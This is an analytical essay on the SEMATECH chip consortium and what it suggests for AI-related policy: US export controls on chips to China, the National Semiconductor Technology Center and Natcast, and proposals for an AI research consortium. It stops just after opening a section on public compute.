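# SEMATECH as a precedent in AI policy on chips, export controls and public compute

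## What was SEMATECH, and did it work?

SEMATECH, short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology, was a non-profit research consortium that 14 American chipmakers set up in 1987 to win back the lead in chip manufacturing they had lost to Japan. The US government paid about half its costs until 1996. People still argue about whether it worked, and it is now the American precedent that comes up most readily in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Companies train and run AI models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and the computing power these chips supply is called compute. Only a few firms in a few countries can make the most advanced chips, so governments that want to influence AI tend to start there. Some use industrial policy (subsidies, trade measures or research funding meant to strengthen a chosen industry), and some use export controls (rules that forbid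 the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries or users, or require a licence for it).

American companies led the world in chip production until the early 1980s, but Japan had overtaken them by 1985. Many in both countries believed that government-backed research projects, in which rival Japanese firms had worked together in the late 1970s, had helped Japan do so. At a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said that American plants got 80 to 90 percent of their silicon wafers to the end of the production line, while Japanese plants got 98 percent. He said the Japanese also turned out two to three times as many wafers in a given time with the same machines.

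American makers of chipmaking equipment were losing ground too. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, their share of world sales fell from 69 percent in 1983 to about 51 percent in 1988, while the Japanese share rose from about a quarter to about 40 percent. (The digitised text of the report gives the American share in 1988 as 61 percent, almost certainly a misread 51, since 61 and 40 add up to more than 100.) In lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto the silicon, the American share fell from 71 percent to 29 percent.

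A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in 1987 that the loss would eventually weaken American weapons. Because of that argument, Congress set aside the objection that the federal government should not help particular companies.

### How the consortium worked

Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Defense Department matched the members' money with up to $100 million a year, for a total budget of roughly $200 million. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, point out that these limits burdened small firms most, since a company with sales under $100 million paid more than 1 percent and one with sales over $1.5 billion paid less. Cypress Semiconductor and other small chipmakers stayed out, saying they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a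 year. Foreign-owned firms could not join. In 1988 the consortium turned away a Japanese applicant with American operations, which Irwin and Klenow identify as Hitachi and other economists as NEC.

Sources give two totals for the federal contribution to SEMATECH. The $500 million figure covers the original commitment of $100 million a year for five years. Moore's total of about $850 million also includes a four-year extension, which averaged just under $90 million a year. The larger figure is the right one for comparisons with later programmes.

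SEMATECH's members controlled it. Their executives held every board seat except one for the equipment suppliers' association and a non-voting one for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Congress had limited the Pentagon's power to change the research programme, and the federal money came as grants, without the fixed milestones of a defence contract. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a paper by Thomas Howell and Charles Wessner for CSIS, a Washington think tank, draws lessons from this arrangement for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, the research consortium that Congress created in 2022.

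SEMATECH did pre-competitive research, which rivals can share because it comes before the products on which they compete. It could not sell chips. A 1984 law had already reduced the antitrust risk of such joint work. About 220 of its roughly 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were engineers on loan from member companies, who stayed for 6 to 30 months and then took what they had learned back to their employers. The members were slow to trust one another. According to a National Academies record, William Spencer, chief executive from 1990 to 1997, remembered an engineer whose employer had told her to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet."

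Once the engineers did talk, they found that their companies were guarding much the same secrets and were stuck on much the same problems. SEMATECH built several routines on that discovery. In blind benchmarking, each member submitted about 50 measures of its factories' performance and received everyone's figures with the names removed, so it could recognise only its own. One company learned that it paid more for electricity than any other member and used the data to negotiate lower rates. The consortium also promoted shared technology roadmaps, which set out what the whole industry would need and by when, so that toolmakers could plan for it. Because members owned about 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity, they could set common standards for testing new equipment and for the software that linked machines on a factory floor. Suppliers that had customised a tool for every buyer could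 then build closer to one specification.

### The turn to suppliers, and GCA

The original plan was different. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described a programme in three phases, each with finer circuits than the last, ending in world leadership. More than 80 percent of the budget was to go into the consortium's own factory, where members would develop manufacturing methods together. Moore describes several problems in the first years: some members expected to receive the next generation of technology while others expected joint research on manufacturing; production lines were expensive; and the engineers found that they could learn little about manufacturing without running a line at full volume.

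In 1989 an internal SEMATECH study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. At that rate there would soon be few American suppliers left. SEMATECH therefore shifted from research among chipmakers to paying equipment makers to improve existing tools or develop new ones. The budget for projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) judged that assessing the suppliers properly at the outset would have got money to the critical projects sooner and might have led to a cheaper factory. By then SEMATECH was using only about 60 percent of its factory's capacity.

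SEMATECH lost members over this change. LSI Logic and Micron announced their departure in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that they had joined a consortium to develop chipmaking processes and it was now giving money to equipment companies. SEMATECH had also at first made suppliers wait a year before selling non-members any tools it had helped develop. It dropped that rule in late 1991 after suppliers and outsiders protested, leaving members only the right to buy first.

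The same policy led to SEMATECH's worst failure. GCA, a Massachusetts company, made steppers, the lithography machines that expose a wafer one patch at a time. SEMATECH's money modernised the factory, but too few chipmakers wanted the product, and GCA closed in 1993. CSIS puts the cost of the attempted rescue at $75 million, while press coverage at the time of the closure reported $60 million in government funds. Either figure is about a third of SEMATECH's annual budget. Separately, Tech Monitor reported that GCA's parent company, General Signal, expected to take a $58.2 million charge against its own earnings when it put the business up for sale. Critics concluded that SEMATECH had tried to save American companies in a business that was already global.

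### Did it revive the industry?

The case for SEMATECH begins with American firms' gains in market share. According to CSIS, their share of the world chip market rose from 43 percent in 1988 to 48 percent in 1994, while Japanese firms' share fell from 46 percent to 36 percent. American equipment makers had drawn level with Japan's by 1992. CSIS also cites an estimate that better equipment cut Japan's advantage in yield, the share of chips that come out usable, from 50 percent in 1985 to 9 percent in 1991. That comparison starts two years before SEMATECH existed, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

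Going beyond dates and trends requires a comparison with firms that did not join, which Irwin and Klenow attempted. They considered two possible reasons for joining. Members might want to commit one another to research that would also help competitors and that no firm would fund alone, in which case membership should raise their total research spending. Or they might want to stop doing the same work 14 times over, in which case it should fall. In the second case, let θ be the value to a member of a dollar spent at SEMATECH, relative to a dollar spent in its own laboratories. If 14 equal members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government matches their contributions, each gets research worth 28θ percent of its sales and can cut its own work by that much. Including its dues, its total research spending falls by 28θ − 1 percent of sales.

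Their data covered 71 American firms between 1970 and 1993, including 6 SEMATECH members. They regressed each firm's ratio of research spending to sales on SEMATECH membership and the previous year's ratio, controlling for the firm, its age and the year. Membership was associated with a ratio 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points lower. Applied to members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion, a drop of 1.4 points is about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending. In the model above, a θ of only about 0.09 would produce that drop. Every member could save money even if each consortium dollar replaced only nine cents of its in-house research. The estimates for investment and productivity were too imprecise to support any conclusion.

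Irwin and Klenow read the result as evidence that SEMATECH's members shared research. They see this as an argument against the subsidy, because firms that save money by pooling research have a strong incentive to do so without public help.

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reworked the same data and found several errors. The published table had swapped the results for two measures of research spending. One coefficient, printed as −1.04 points, came out at −0.01. A dozen of the 71 firms did not make semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, most of their estimates still pointed to lower spending by members, but the margins of error were so wide that they put little trust in them. They also questioned the reasoning. If shared research complements a firm's own work instead of replacing it, sharing can make further projects worth starting,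 and spending may rise. And a subsidy can be justified even where nothing leaks to competitors, because an inventor rarely captures the full value of an invention to society. Members probably did spend somewhat less on research, but the $300 million figure is much less certain, and neither finding settles whether the public money was well spent.

Other evidence comes from SEMATECH's members. Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, calculated members' private rate of return on a sample of projects finished by April 1993. They had to rely on what companies told them, and no member had systematically tracked its benefits. Where a company would not guess, they entered zero, which probably makes their rate too low. They did not estimate the return to society. Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient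 production, while contributing about $17 million a year to SEMATECH. That is impressive if accurate, but it is Intel's own estimate, and the largest members had the most say over the research. SEMATECH's later promotional claims are even harder to use. Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model* reported a SEMATECH strategist's claim of a 540 percent annual return to members, while CSIS repeats a claim of 20 to 1. Both figures accompany the same claim of $2 billion in benefits over five years.

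In a 1996 doctoral thesis that Flamm and Wang summarise, John Horrigan looked at how share prices moved around SEMATECH's technical announcements. Members that made both chips and the computers or other systems that used them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained strongly. Pure chipmakers such as Intel gained little, and there were signs that some non-members also gained. If investors judged correctly, part of the benefit went to the industry's customers and to firms that had paid nothing towards SEMATECH.

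The gains from SEMATECH's research don't establish that it revived the whole industry, because there are other strong explanations for the revival. American chip firms' profits began to recover in 1988, when the consortium had barely started operating. Irwin and Klenow list three other changes at about that time: the dollar fell steeply, which made American chips cheaper abroad; a trade agreement with Japan took effect; and memory chips, Japan's strength, lost importance relative to microprocessors. They thought these changes might explain most of the turnaround.

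In the 1986 trade agreement, Japan agreed to stop its firms selling chips below cost in America and in third countries, and to open its own market. Higher prices at first brought Japanese producers a windfall, but they also made it easier for American firms to invest. The Reagan administration enforced the deal with sanctions on Japanese goods that contained chips. SEMATECH played no part in the agreement or in Intel's decision, also in the mid-1980s, to abandon memory for microprocessors.

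Another factor was Korea, whose government supported cheap finance for memory-chip production by the country's conglomerates from the late 1980s. No study isolates the effect of this support, but market shares are suggestive. Between 1988 and 1994, Japan lost 10 percentage points of the world market. The United States gained 5 and producers in other countries gained the other 5, while Korean firms were competing in the products Japan depended on. Some of Japan's decline was therefore not an American achievement.

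The evidence does not show whether joint research, trade policy or the companies' own investment mattered most to the recovery. Howell and Wessner compare the three to the legs of a stool and call the question pointless, but it is the main one for someone deciding whether to build another consortium. A National Academies committee concluded in 2003 that SEMATECH's contribution was significant but best understood as "one element of a series of public policy initiatives," which seems about right. There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that SEMATECH improved relations between chipmakers and their suppliers and spared members some duplicated work. Suppliers had doubts at first. Of the 31 whose executives GAO interviewed in 1990, 28 supported the consortium's efforts, but 16 were unsure that it would significantly strengthen their industry.

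### After the federal money

In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up its federal matching funds. Moore recalled that this surprised people in Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own." The payments ended in fiscal 1996. Flamm and Wang describe ending the funding as a mutual decision, and Irwin and Klenow mention reports of a 1987 understanding that the money would stop after ten years if the consortium succeeded. *193-nanometer lithography next challenge for Sematech*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, says Congress withdrew its support because the purpose had been achieved.

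SEMATECH's members kept funding it after the public subsidy ended. Its budget settled at about $150 million a year, less than the old total but more than the roughly $100 million the members had contributed before. Flamm and Wang regard this continued funding as the one certain fact about SEMATECH's value. It shows that the work was worth the price to the members, but not that they would have started it without public money. Clark McFadden, who chaired the session at which Moore spoke, thought they probably would not have.

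SEMATECH lost its national purpose faster than it lost its funding. In 1995 it decided to work with foreign companies on equipment for larger, 300-millimetre wafers, since toolmakers could not afford to develop a separate version for each customer. Foreign chipmakers then joined, and in 1999 the whole organisation became International SEMATECH, with eight American and five foreign members. Howell and Wessner think the loss of public funding did lasting damage, because it left the consortium with less to invest and less reason to attend to American needs. They contrast it with IMEC, a Belgian research centre that after 40 years still gets a quarter of its much larger budget from public funds. SEMATECH moved to Albany in 2007 with money from New York State, and in 2015, after a long decline, a branch of the state's public university absorbed what remained.

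## What does SEMATECH show about export controls against China?

*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018), an early paper on AI and chips, lists SEMATECH and export controls among three US government responses to the movement of chipmaking to Asia. The government required licences to export powerful computers to certain countries. In the 1980s and 1990s it helped pay for SEMATECH. From 2004 its Trusted Foundry programme gave accredited American chipmakers long-term contracts to guarantee the military and intelligence agencies a safe supply of chips.

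These policies have different purposes, so success with one is weak evidence about the others. A licence requirement keeps technology from foreigners, Trusted Foundry bought chips for the government, and SEMATECH tried to make American firms better at manufacturing. Trusted Foundry depended almost entirely on IBM. In 2014 IBM announced that it would give up its loss-making chip plants, and it paid GlobalFoundries, which is owned by the emirate of Abu Dhabi, $1.5 billion to take them.

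SEMATECH has the better reputation. Hwang calls its ultimate impact disputed but thinks the consensus is favourable. His evidence is a National Academies review. He quotes it as saying that the effort was "key among elements in the industry's revival" and that it contributed "respectively" to financial health and product quality. "Respectively" suggests that the original sentence was about two policies, probably the 1986 trade agreement and SEMATECH. If so, the review credited SEMATECH in that sentence only with contributing to product quality.

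### A plan to protect and promote

In January 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published a much more detailed plan, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021). It divided chip policy into measures that "protect" the American and allied lead, chiefly export controls, and measures that "promote" it, such as research funding and subsidies for factories. The controls would apply to chokepoints, the inputs to chipmaking that only a few countries can supply and can therefore withhold.

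In a companion report, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) estimated that American firms contributed 39 percent of the value of the world's chip supply chain. Firms from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan contributed another 53 percent, and Chinese firms 6 percent. For the tools used in chip factories, the Chinese share was 1 percent.

Khan wanted China to keep buying its advanced chips abroad. Without foreign tools and materials, China could not build advanced factories, so the United States and its allies could decide which Chinese buyers got finished chips. They would refuse the military and human-rights violators but keep selling to ordinary businesses. He warned that a broad ban on chip sales to China could irreparably harm the American chip industry.

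The main choice was how old a technology the controls should cover. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology, or node, in nanometres (nm), and each new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. In 2021 the most advanced factories were making 5 nm chips, while China's own firms were making small quantities of 14 nm chips. The brief compares four cut-offs.

| Controls apply at or below | Characteristic tools | Cost of chips China could still make, relative to 5 nm | Chinese spending on tools affected (2021 forecast) | Toolmakers' lost margin over two years |
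|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Mostly immersion lithography | 25 times | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nm | Immersion lithography (essential), tools for new transistor materials | 13 times | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 5 nm | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | Less than twice | $0 | Minimal |

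Controls on tools for 45 nm chips would come too late to take those chips away from China, which already had many factories at that level, even though this cut-off looks the most damaging. Controls at 5 nm would cost the toolmakers nothing, because China was buying no such tools, but would achieve little, because the next-best chips were less than twice as expensive. Khan thought controls at 28 or 16 nm would stay effective for longer. China was trying to develop its own 28 nm tools but might struggle, and it had no comprehensive effort to develop 16 nm tools.

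No country could do this alone. The United States makes neither EUV nor immersion lithography machines. Only the Netherlands makes EUV machines, and only the Netherlands and Japan make immersion machines. Khan therefore proposed using research funding to compensate toolmakers in all the participating countries for their losses.

Factories in China were forecast to spend $13.2 billion on tools in 2021. American, Japanese and Dutch firms had 94 percent of the market and a gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of making the goods) of 45 percent, so losing all these sales would cost them about $5.6 billion a year. Khan assumed that new factories elsewhere would take two years to replace the orders, which brings the total loss to $11.2 billion. A 28 nm cut-off affects 56 percent of the spending, which reduces the loss to the $6.3 billion in the table.

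The brief mentions SEMATECH only in an endnote to this proposal. Khan calls the two programmes similar, except that SEMATECH's members paid part of the cost and the new programme would be shorter. The endnote also puts SEMATECH's public funding at $100 million over six years, but the government paid about that much every year. The companion report's chapter on research notes that rival chip firms often work together, but does not mention SEMATECH.

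The two programmes are less alike than the endnote suggests. SEMATECH helped American firms catch up and at first admitted no foreign ones. Khan's proposed funding would compensate leading firms for giving up sales, and a large part of it would go to Dutch and Japanese companies. At 28 nm, it would be about seven times the total federal contribution to SEMATECH, without adjusting for inflation. Khan also expected that firms might have to use the money to replace some of their own research spending, because laboratories cannot grow quickly. This would be a serious objection if the aim were more research, but the aim is compensation. Irwin and Klenow thought they saw the same substitution among SEMATECH's members.

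### Another reading of the dispute with Japan

Branstetter (2024), in *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World*, also begins with the 1980s, but he doubts that SEMATECH and the trade measures against Japan achieved much. Chip production kept moving to Asia despite them. In his account, American firms recovered by going along with the move. A new generation of firms designed chips, paid specialists such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them, and put the savings into new products. Meanwhile, the best opportunities in computing were shifting from hardware to software, and American firms could hire more immigrant software engineers than Japanese firms could.

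Branstetter draws on this history to recommend that the United States issue up to 500,000 H-1B visas a year to skilled workers for at least five years. He would also spend more on chip design, design software and toolmaking, where American firms lead, and help allies such as South Korea and Japan build advanced factories. He thinks the controls on China and the present subsidies will not be enough to preserve the American lead, though he does not oppose the controls.

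Branstetter's argument is persuasive about where companies make chips, but that is a poor test of SEMATECH because the consortium spent much of its money on toolmakers from the early 1990s. He doesn't estimate what SEMATECH itself achieved, and toolmaking is one of the strengths he wants to build on.

### The controls in force

The US government went further on finished chips than Khan had recommended. In October 2022 it cut off exports of the most advanced chips to all Chinese firms, including civilian ones, and restricted the tools and components for making them. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, and allies adopted similar ones. In March 2025 the Trump administration blacklisted dozens more Chinese organisations.

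The newest rule addresses a gap that Khan pointed out in 2021. Chinese companies can rent computing power on chips they are not allowed to buy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule that increases scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), it restricts exports to centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. Exporters will also need licences to ship to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (Political Wire 2026). Sources differ on when the rule takes effect. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip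 Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes 2026) gives 19 November, while *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (Inquisitr 2026) gives a date 90 days after the announcement.

Export policy has loosened as well as tightened. The Commerce Department can approve sales to China of the H200, an AI processor made by the American company Nvidia. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to approve these sales faster.

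The rules on chipmaking tools are also in dispute. In February 2026, House members from both parties asked for China-wide controls on critical tools, parts and servicing, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export-Control on Chipmaking Tools Bound for China* (2026). They argued that rules aimed at named companies are hard to enforce once a machine is in the country.

### Are they working?

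CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* presents the controls as a short-term measure that cannot replace investment at home. Two of its three authors, Howell and Wessner, also wrote about the lessons of SEMATECH for CSIS, though they don't mention the consortium here. They grant that the first controls hurt China, where some chip prices jumped and firms cut staff. But before the controls, the Chinese government had mostly subsidised factories, assuming it could keep buying Western technology. Afterwards, it began to fund research on a large scale.

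CSIS cites several signs of China's progress in chips. Huawei, the telecoms company that the United States cut off in 2019, was selling products with advanced semiconductors again by 2024. One of its phone series used 33 components from China and 5 from elsewhere. China's share of the world memory-chip market rose from almost nothing to 5 percent in five years.

Controls on chipmaking machines should also be harder to evade than controls on chips. Chips are easier to smuggle because they are small and factories make them by the million. Huawei also reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to manufacture about 2 million components for its AI processors. Chipmaking machines are heavy and few, and buyers usually need the maker's help to install them.

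Critics also worry about the effect on American firms, which fund research from their sales. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, argued in 2019 that strict controls would harm the American economy. Khan cites its work and shares some of the concern. After the 2019 measures against Huawei, the median revenue of leading American chip firms fell by 4 to 9 percent, and Huawei began turning to suppliers in other countries. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* similarly argues that controls have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American chipmaking tools.

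Defenders of the controls disagree with critics about the results so far. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* concludes that restrictions on tools have "significantly set back" Chinese production of AI chips and support a strong American advantage in AI infrastructure. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025), a former official who worked on the policy, urged Congress to strengthen the controls.

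Khan had already answered the point about revenue by arguing that the world needs roughly the same number of chips wherever firms make them. If China doesn't build a factory, someone else will, and will buy the same tools. On this view, toolmakers lose two years of orders and little after that. The argument holds only while Chinese toolmakers cannot supply the tools themselves, which is why he wanted controls only on items that China could not make, and only with the agreement of every country that could.

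China wanted to supply its own chips before the controls began. Hwang describes a 2014 Chinese government plan to lead the whole chip supply chain by 2030, with $100 billion to $150 billion of public and private money. The controls probably changed where the money went and made Chinese buyers more willing to use domestic products.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Most of the progress that CSIS lists is in phones, memory and laboratory results, and a country can make a good phone processor without being able to make AI chips cheaply in very large numbers. If Huawei had to trick TSMC into making 2 million components, Chinese factories probably could not supply enough of them at the time. That supports the claim of a setback but doesn't show how long it will last.

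### Is China now where America was in 1987?

SEMATECH strengthened American firms against competitors from Japan, an ally, and came with no ban on selling chip technology to that country. It is therefore a precedent for the "promote" half of Khan's plan but hardly for the "protect" half. SEMATECH may have helped the "protect" half indirectly by supporting American toolmakers, whose strength the export controls depend on. But that was decades ago, and the most important machines are Dutch and Japanese.

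The closest SEMATECH came to an export control was its one-year wait for non-members, which it dropped after suppliers protested. The rule delayed sales rather than banning them, and it also applied to American non-members, but the episode fits the worry that toolmakers cannot easily do without the customers they lose to an export control.

Cold War export controls on the Soviet Union are a better precedent than SEMATECH for withholding technology. Khan cites a 1986 CIA estimate that the Soviet Union, already eight to nine years behind in chips, would have fallen another decade behind without Western technology. CSIS rejects the comparison with China because the goods at issue then were mostly large and slow to change, and the Soviet Union bought little from America except grain.

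Two more recent cases in Khan's brief show customers finding other suppliers. China briefly curbed its exports of rare earths (metals used in electronics) in 2010, and its share of world production fell from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018. In 2019 Japan restricted sales of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. This put Samsung's factories at risk, and Korean firms began developing replacements. Lithography machines are much harder to replace. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, took ten years after first selling one to produce a version fit for mass production.

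SEMATECH may be more useful as a guide to China's prospects. In 1987 the United States was the country trying to catch up, and it justified its government-backed programme on national security grounds. Neither Branstetter nor CSIS draws this parallel, but parts of it fit. SEMATECH focused first on its own factory and later on toolmakers. In an early round of Chinese subsidies, 65 percent went to factories and only 8 percent to tools and materials. Export controls have since pushed China towards its own suppliers.

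Export controls have also given Chinese toolmakers customers, which the stepper maker GCA lacked. Chinese chipmakers that cannot buy the best foreign tools have to consider domestic ones, even if they are mediocre, and their orders give the toolmakers money and practice.

In other ways China's position is much harder. The United States still had a large toolmaking industry in 1987, and American chipmakers could buy Japanese machines whenever their own suppliers fell short. China has to replace foreign suppliers at many steps at once. Howell and Wessner conclude in their CSIS paper on SEMATECH that the consortium failed to create an all-domestic supply chain, which is what China is now attempting.

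Khan put China's chip subsidies at $15 billion a year, about 75 times SEMATECH's annual budget, without adjusting for inflation. But lithography, where SEMATECH had its worst failure, is also the most important chokepoint for China. CSET estimated in 2021 that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines and might never succeed.

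## Could the consortium be copied for chip research or public AI compute?

Congress has already tried to copy SEMATECH. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for chip research and told the Commerce Department to set up the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a consortium of companies, universities and government agencies. By January 2025 the department had promised up to $7.4 billion to Natcast, a new non-profit, to run it. By comparison, the federal government gave SEMATECH about $850 million in total, or roughly $2 billion in today's money. The department cancelled the Natcast deal in August 2025, and Natcast closed the next month.

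### The design of the NSTC

Howell and Wessner wrote their CSIS paper while the department was still planning the centre. They wanted the centre to copy SEMATECH's industry leadership, grant funding and freedom to change course, and they thought the freedom depended on the other two. SEMATECH dropped a plan to build new cleanrooms for each generation of chips, and it cut its planned staff from 750 to 650 to free money for research. It also moved from joint research to helping toolmakers, although DARPA was uneasy about losing the longer-term work. They argued that a contract with fixed targets would very likely have broken up the consortium. They also concluded from SEMATECH's failure to build an all-American supply chain that the new centre should work with trusted partners in Europe and Japan.

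The Department of Commerce's *Consortium Agreement to Establish the National Semiconductor Technology Center* gave federal agencies, rather than industry, control of the centre's steering committee, with six of its seven votes. The seventh went to someone from the private sector, whom the Secretary of Commerce had to approve. Natcast had its own board and had to consult companies about strategy. But *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports a former board member's complaint that the department could veto every programme. Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, however, thought the department had too little control.

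People also disagreed about what the NSTC should study. SIA (2024), the chip industry's trade association, wanted the industry's priorities to drive the research. In *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), a paper for the think tank Institute for Progress, Arrian Ebrahimi and Jordan Schneider argued that the centre should instead take on long-term problems that no company has enough reason to tackle.

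Ebrahimi and Schneider give several examples. Startups develop prototypes on precise laboratory equipment and find out only later, when their early funding is running out, whether ordinary factory machines can make them. Chipmakers hesitate to try new materials that might contaminate a working production line. In AI, neural networks took off because processors designed for video games happened to suit them, and promising methods that run badly on those processors get less of a chance. They wanted the NSTC to run test lines for new materials and to pay for risky AI hardware.

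Ebrahimi and Schneider modelled their proposal for the NSTC more on IMEC, the Belgian research centre, than on SEMATECH. IMEC kept toolmakers and chipmakers working together for 15 years on transistors that combine gallium nitride with silicon, and in December 2023 these transistors outperformed the industry's alternatives. Ebrahimi and Schneider proposed that the NSTC rely mostly on public money for five years, rely more on fees for joint projects in the next five, and only then do much commissioned work for individual companies.

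In early 2025 Ebrahimi and Brady Helwig followed this up with rebuilding.tech's *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*. By then they thought the centre had been too slow and cautious. They asked Congress for five more years of funding after 2027 and wanted Natcast to hire programme managers on rotation from industry and universities, as DARPA does. They warned that it would probably become "an outsourced research service for industry" if it relied on membership fees.

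SEMATECH's record supports the trade association more than the reformers. The consortium did best at the near-term work its members wanted, and they kept paying for it. But companies also have the strongest reasons to fund such work themselves, which was Irwin and Klenow's objection to the subsidy. Riskier research is a better use of public money, but it needs a sponsor willing to wait, and the NSTC did not have one.

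### The end of Natcast

Commerce Secretary Lutnick (2025) wrote to Natcast on 25 August 2025 that its creation had violated federal law. The Government Corporation Control Act forbids agencies from setting up corporations to act on their behalf unless a law specifically allows it. According to the Department of Commerce, Biden officials had tried to get around this by choosing a committee that then chose Natcast's founders. Zhang reports that the Justice Department had earlier suggested informally that the plan was lawful, but it now called the reasoning behind that advice flawed. Lutnick also called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists.

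Natcast had registered 200 companies and universities as members. Six weeks before the letter, Natcast (2025) had celebrated the opening of a centre for EUV lithography in Albany, the city where SEMATECH spent its last years. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) found that the change of plan meant losing at least two years of planning time and spending $64.1 million on closing costs.

In April 2026 the department published a charter under which it will run the NSTC itself. The law calls for the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to take part, but as of May the department had not yet engaged with any of them. According to GAO, it had by then spent about 5 percent of the $11 billion Congress provided for chip research, mostly on its own internal work.

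The department now gives research money to single companies, usually in return for shares. By mid-July it had awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to look for new chipmaking materials, $250 million to I-Pulse for chips that survive harsh environments, and $150 million to xLight for a new light source for EUV machines. It also planned to spend about $2 billion on quantum computing. At the end of July, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* listed another $874 million, including $75 million for Extropic, whose processors compute with random heat fluctuations. The latest final award, announced in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026), gives Diraq, a quantum-computing company, up to $38 million.

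Some of these projects look like the risky bets that Ebrahimi and Schneider wanted. But unlike a consortium, a set of shareholdings gives rival companies no common laboratory and little reason to share results. Two former officials told Zhang they expected the department to use the money to speed up companies' product development instead of funding exploratory research.

The Biden officials who wrote Natcast's ten-year agreement left out the standard clause that lets the government end a contract at will, but the new administration declared the whole agreement void. Nearly all of Natcast's money was federal, so it could not continue alone. SEMATECH's members were already paying half its costs and could keep it going without the subsidy. The legal argument used against Natcast would also have been harder to make against SEMATECH, because chipmakers themselves had founded it.

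This is only one case, and SEMATECH had far longer to prove itself to its members. Still, it suggests that a consortium is safer when companies pay for a large part of it. Companies that pay will also want control over the research, which is what the reformers feared, and a new consortium would probably have to give them some.

### A "SEMATECH for AI"

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposes applying the model to AI itself in *A Proven Playbook for AI Leadership*, an opinion article in The Fulcrum. The article appeared by June 2026 and no earlier than late 2025, because Frazier calls the economist Joel Mokyr a Nobel laureate, which Mokyr became in October 2025, and says the generative AI boom, usually dated from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, is more than three years old.

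Frazier sees a shortage of basic AI research. His consortium would fund pre-competitive research that the market undersupplies and share the results widely. It would study alternatives to large language models and develop tests of what models can do. It would also reduce duplicated work among companies, universities and non-profits, and help the United States keep pace with its rivals. Frazier says that "real private capital" should discipline the consortium, but he gives no budget and does not say how much the government should pay. He wants it to have a narrow scope and no regulatory powers, and to close when its mission is complete, though he sets no date. He does not want it to become a permanent bureaucracy or "a vehicle for industrial policy."

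The last condition is hard to reconcile with the precedent. CSIS recounts that when the chipmakers proposed SEMATECH, a central question was whether the United States should have an industrial policy. The consortium's supporters won the argument. Congress then paid half the cost of a programme to strengthen one chosen industry, which is industrial policy by any ordinary definition.

Frazier may mean something narrower, since he also says that government should not pick winners or micromanage innovation. SEMATECH fits that narrower meaning better, because its members set the research programme. But it still had to choose which toolmakers to support, including GCA. An AI consortium with public money would face similar choices about which alternatives to language models to fund. One without public money could avoid the label, but the case for it would then have to rest on SEMATECH's record after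 1996, which is less inspiring.

He also makes SEMATECH look like a better bargain than it was. He mistakes Intel's annual contribution for its total contribution and compares it with the top of Intel's range of estimated savings.

The research he has in mind also differs from SEMATECH's. SEMATECH worked mostly on manufacturing and moved further from long-term research over time. The closest match on his list is developing tests for AI models, since SEMATECH's members also agreed on common ways to test equipment they all used. The search for something beyond language models is closer to what Ebrahimi and Schneider wanted from the NSTC. "Keeping pace with rivals" is an odd mission for a body that should close when it succeeds, because a country can never finish doing it.

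### Public compute without SEMATECH

Several government programmes already support AI researchers outside the largest companies. They provide public compute (computing power that a government funds or supplies for them) or models that would be expensive to train without it.

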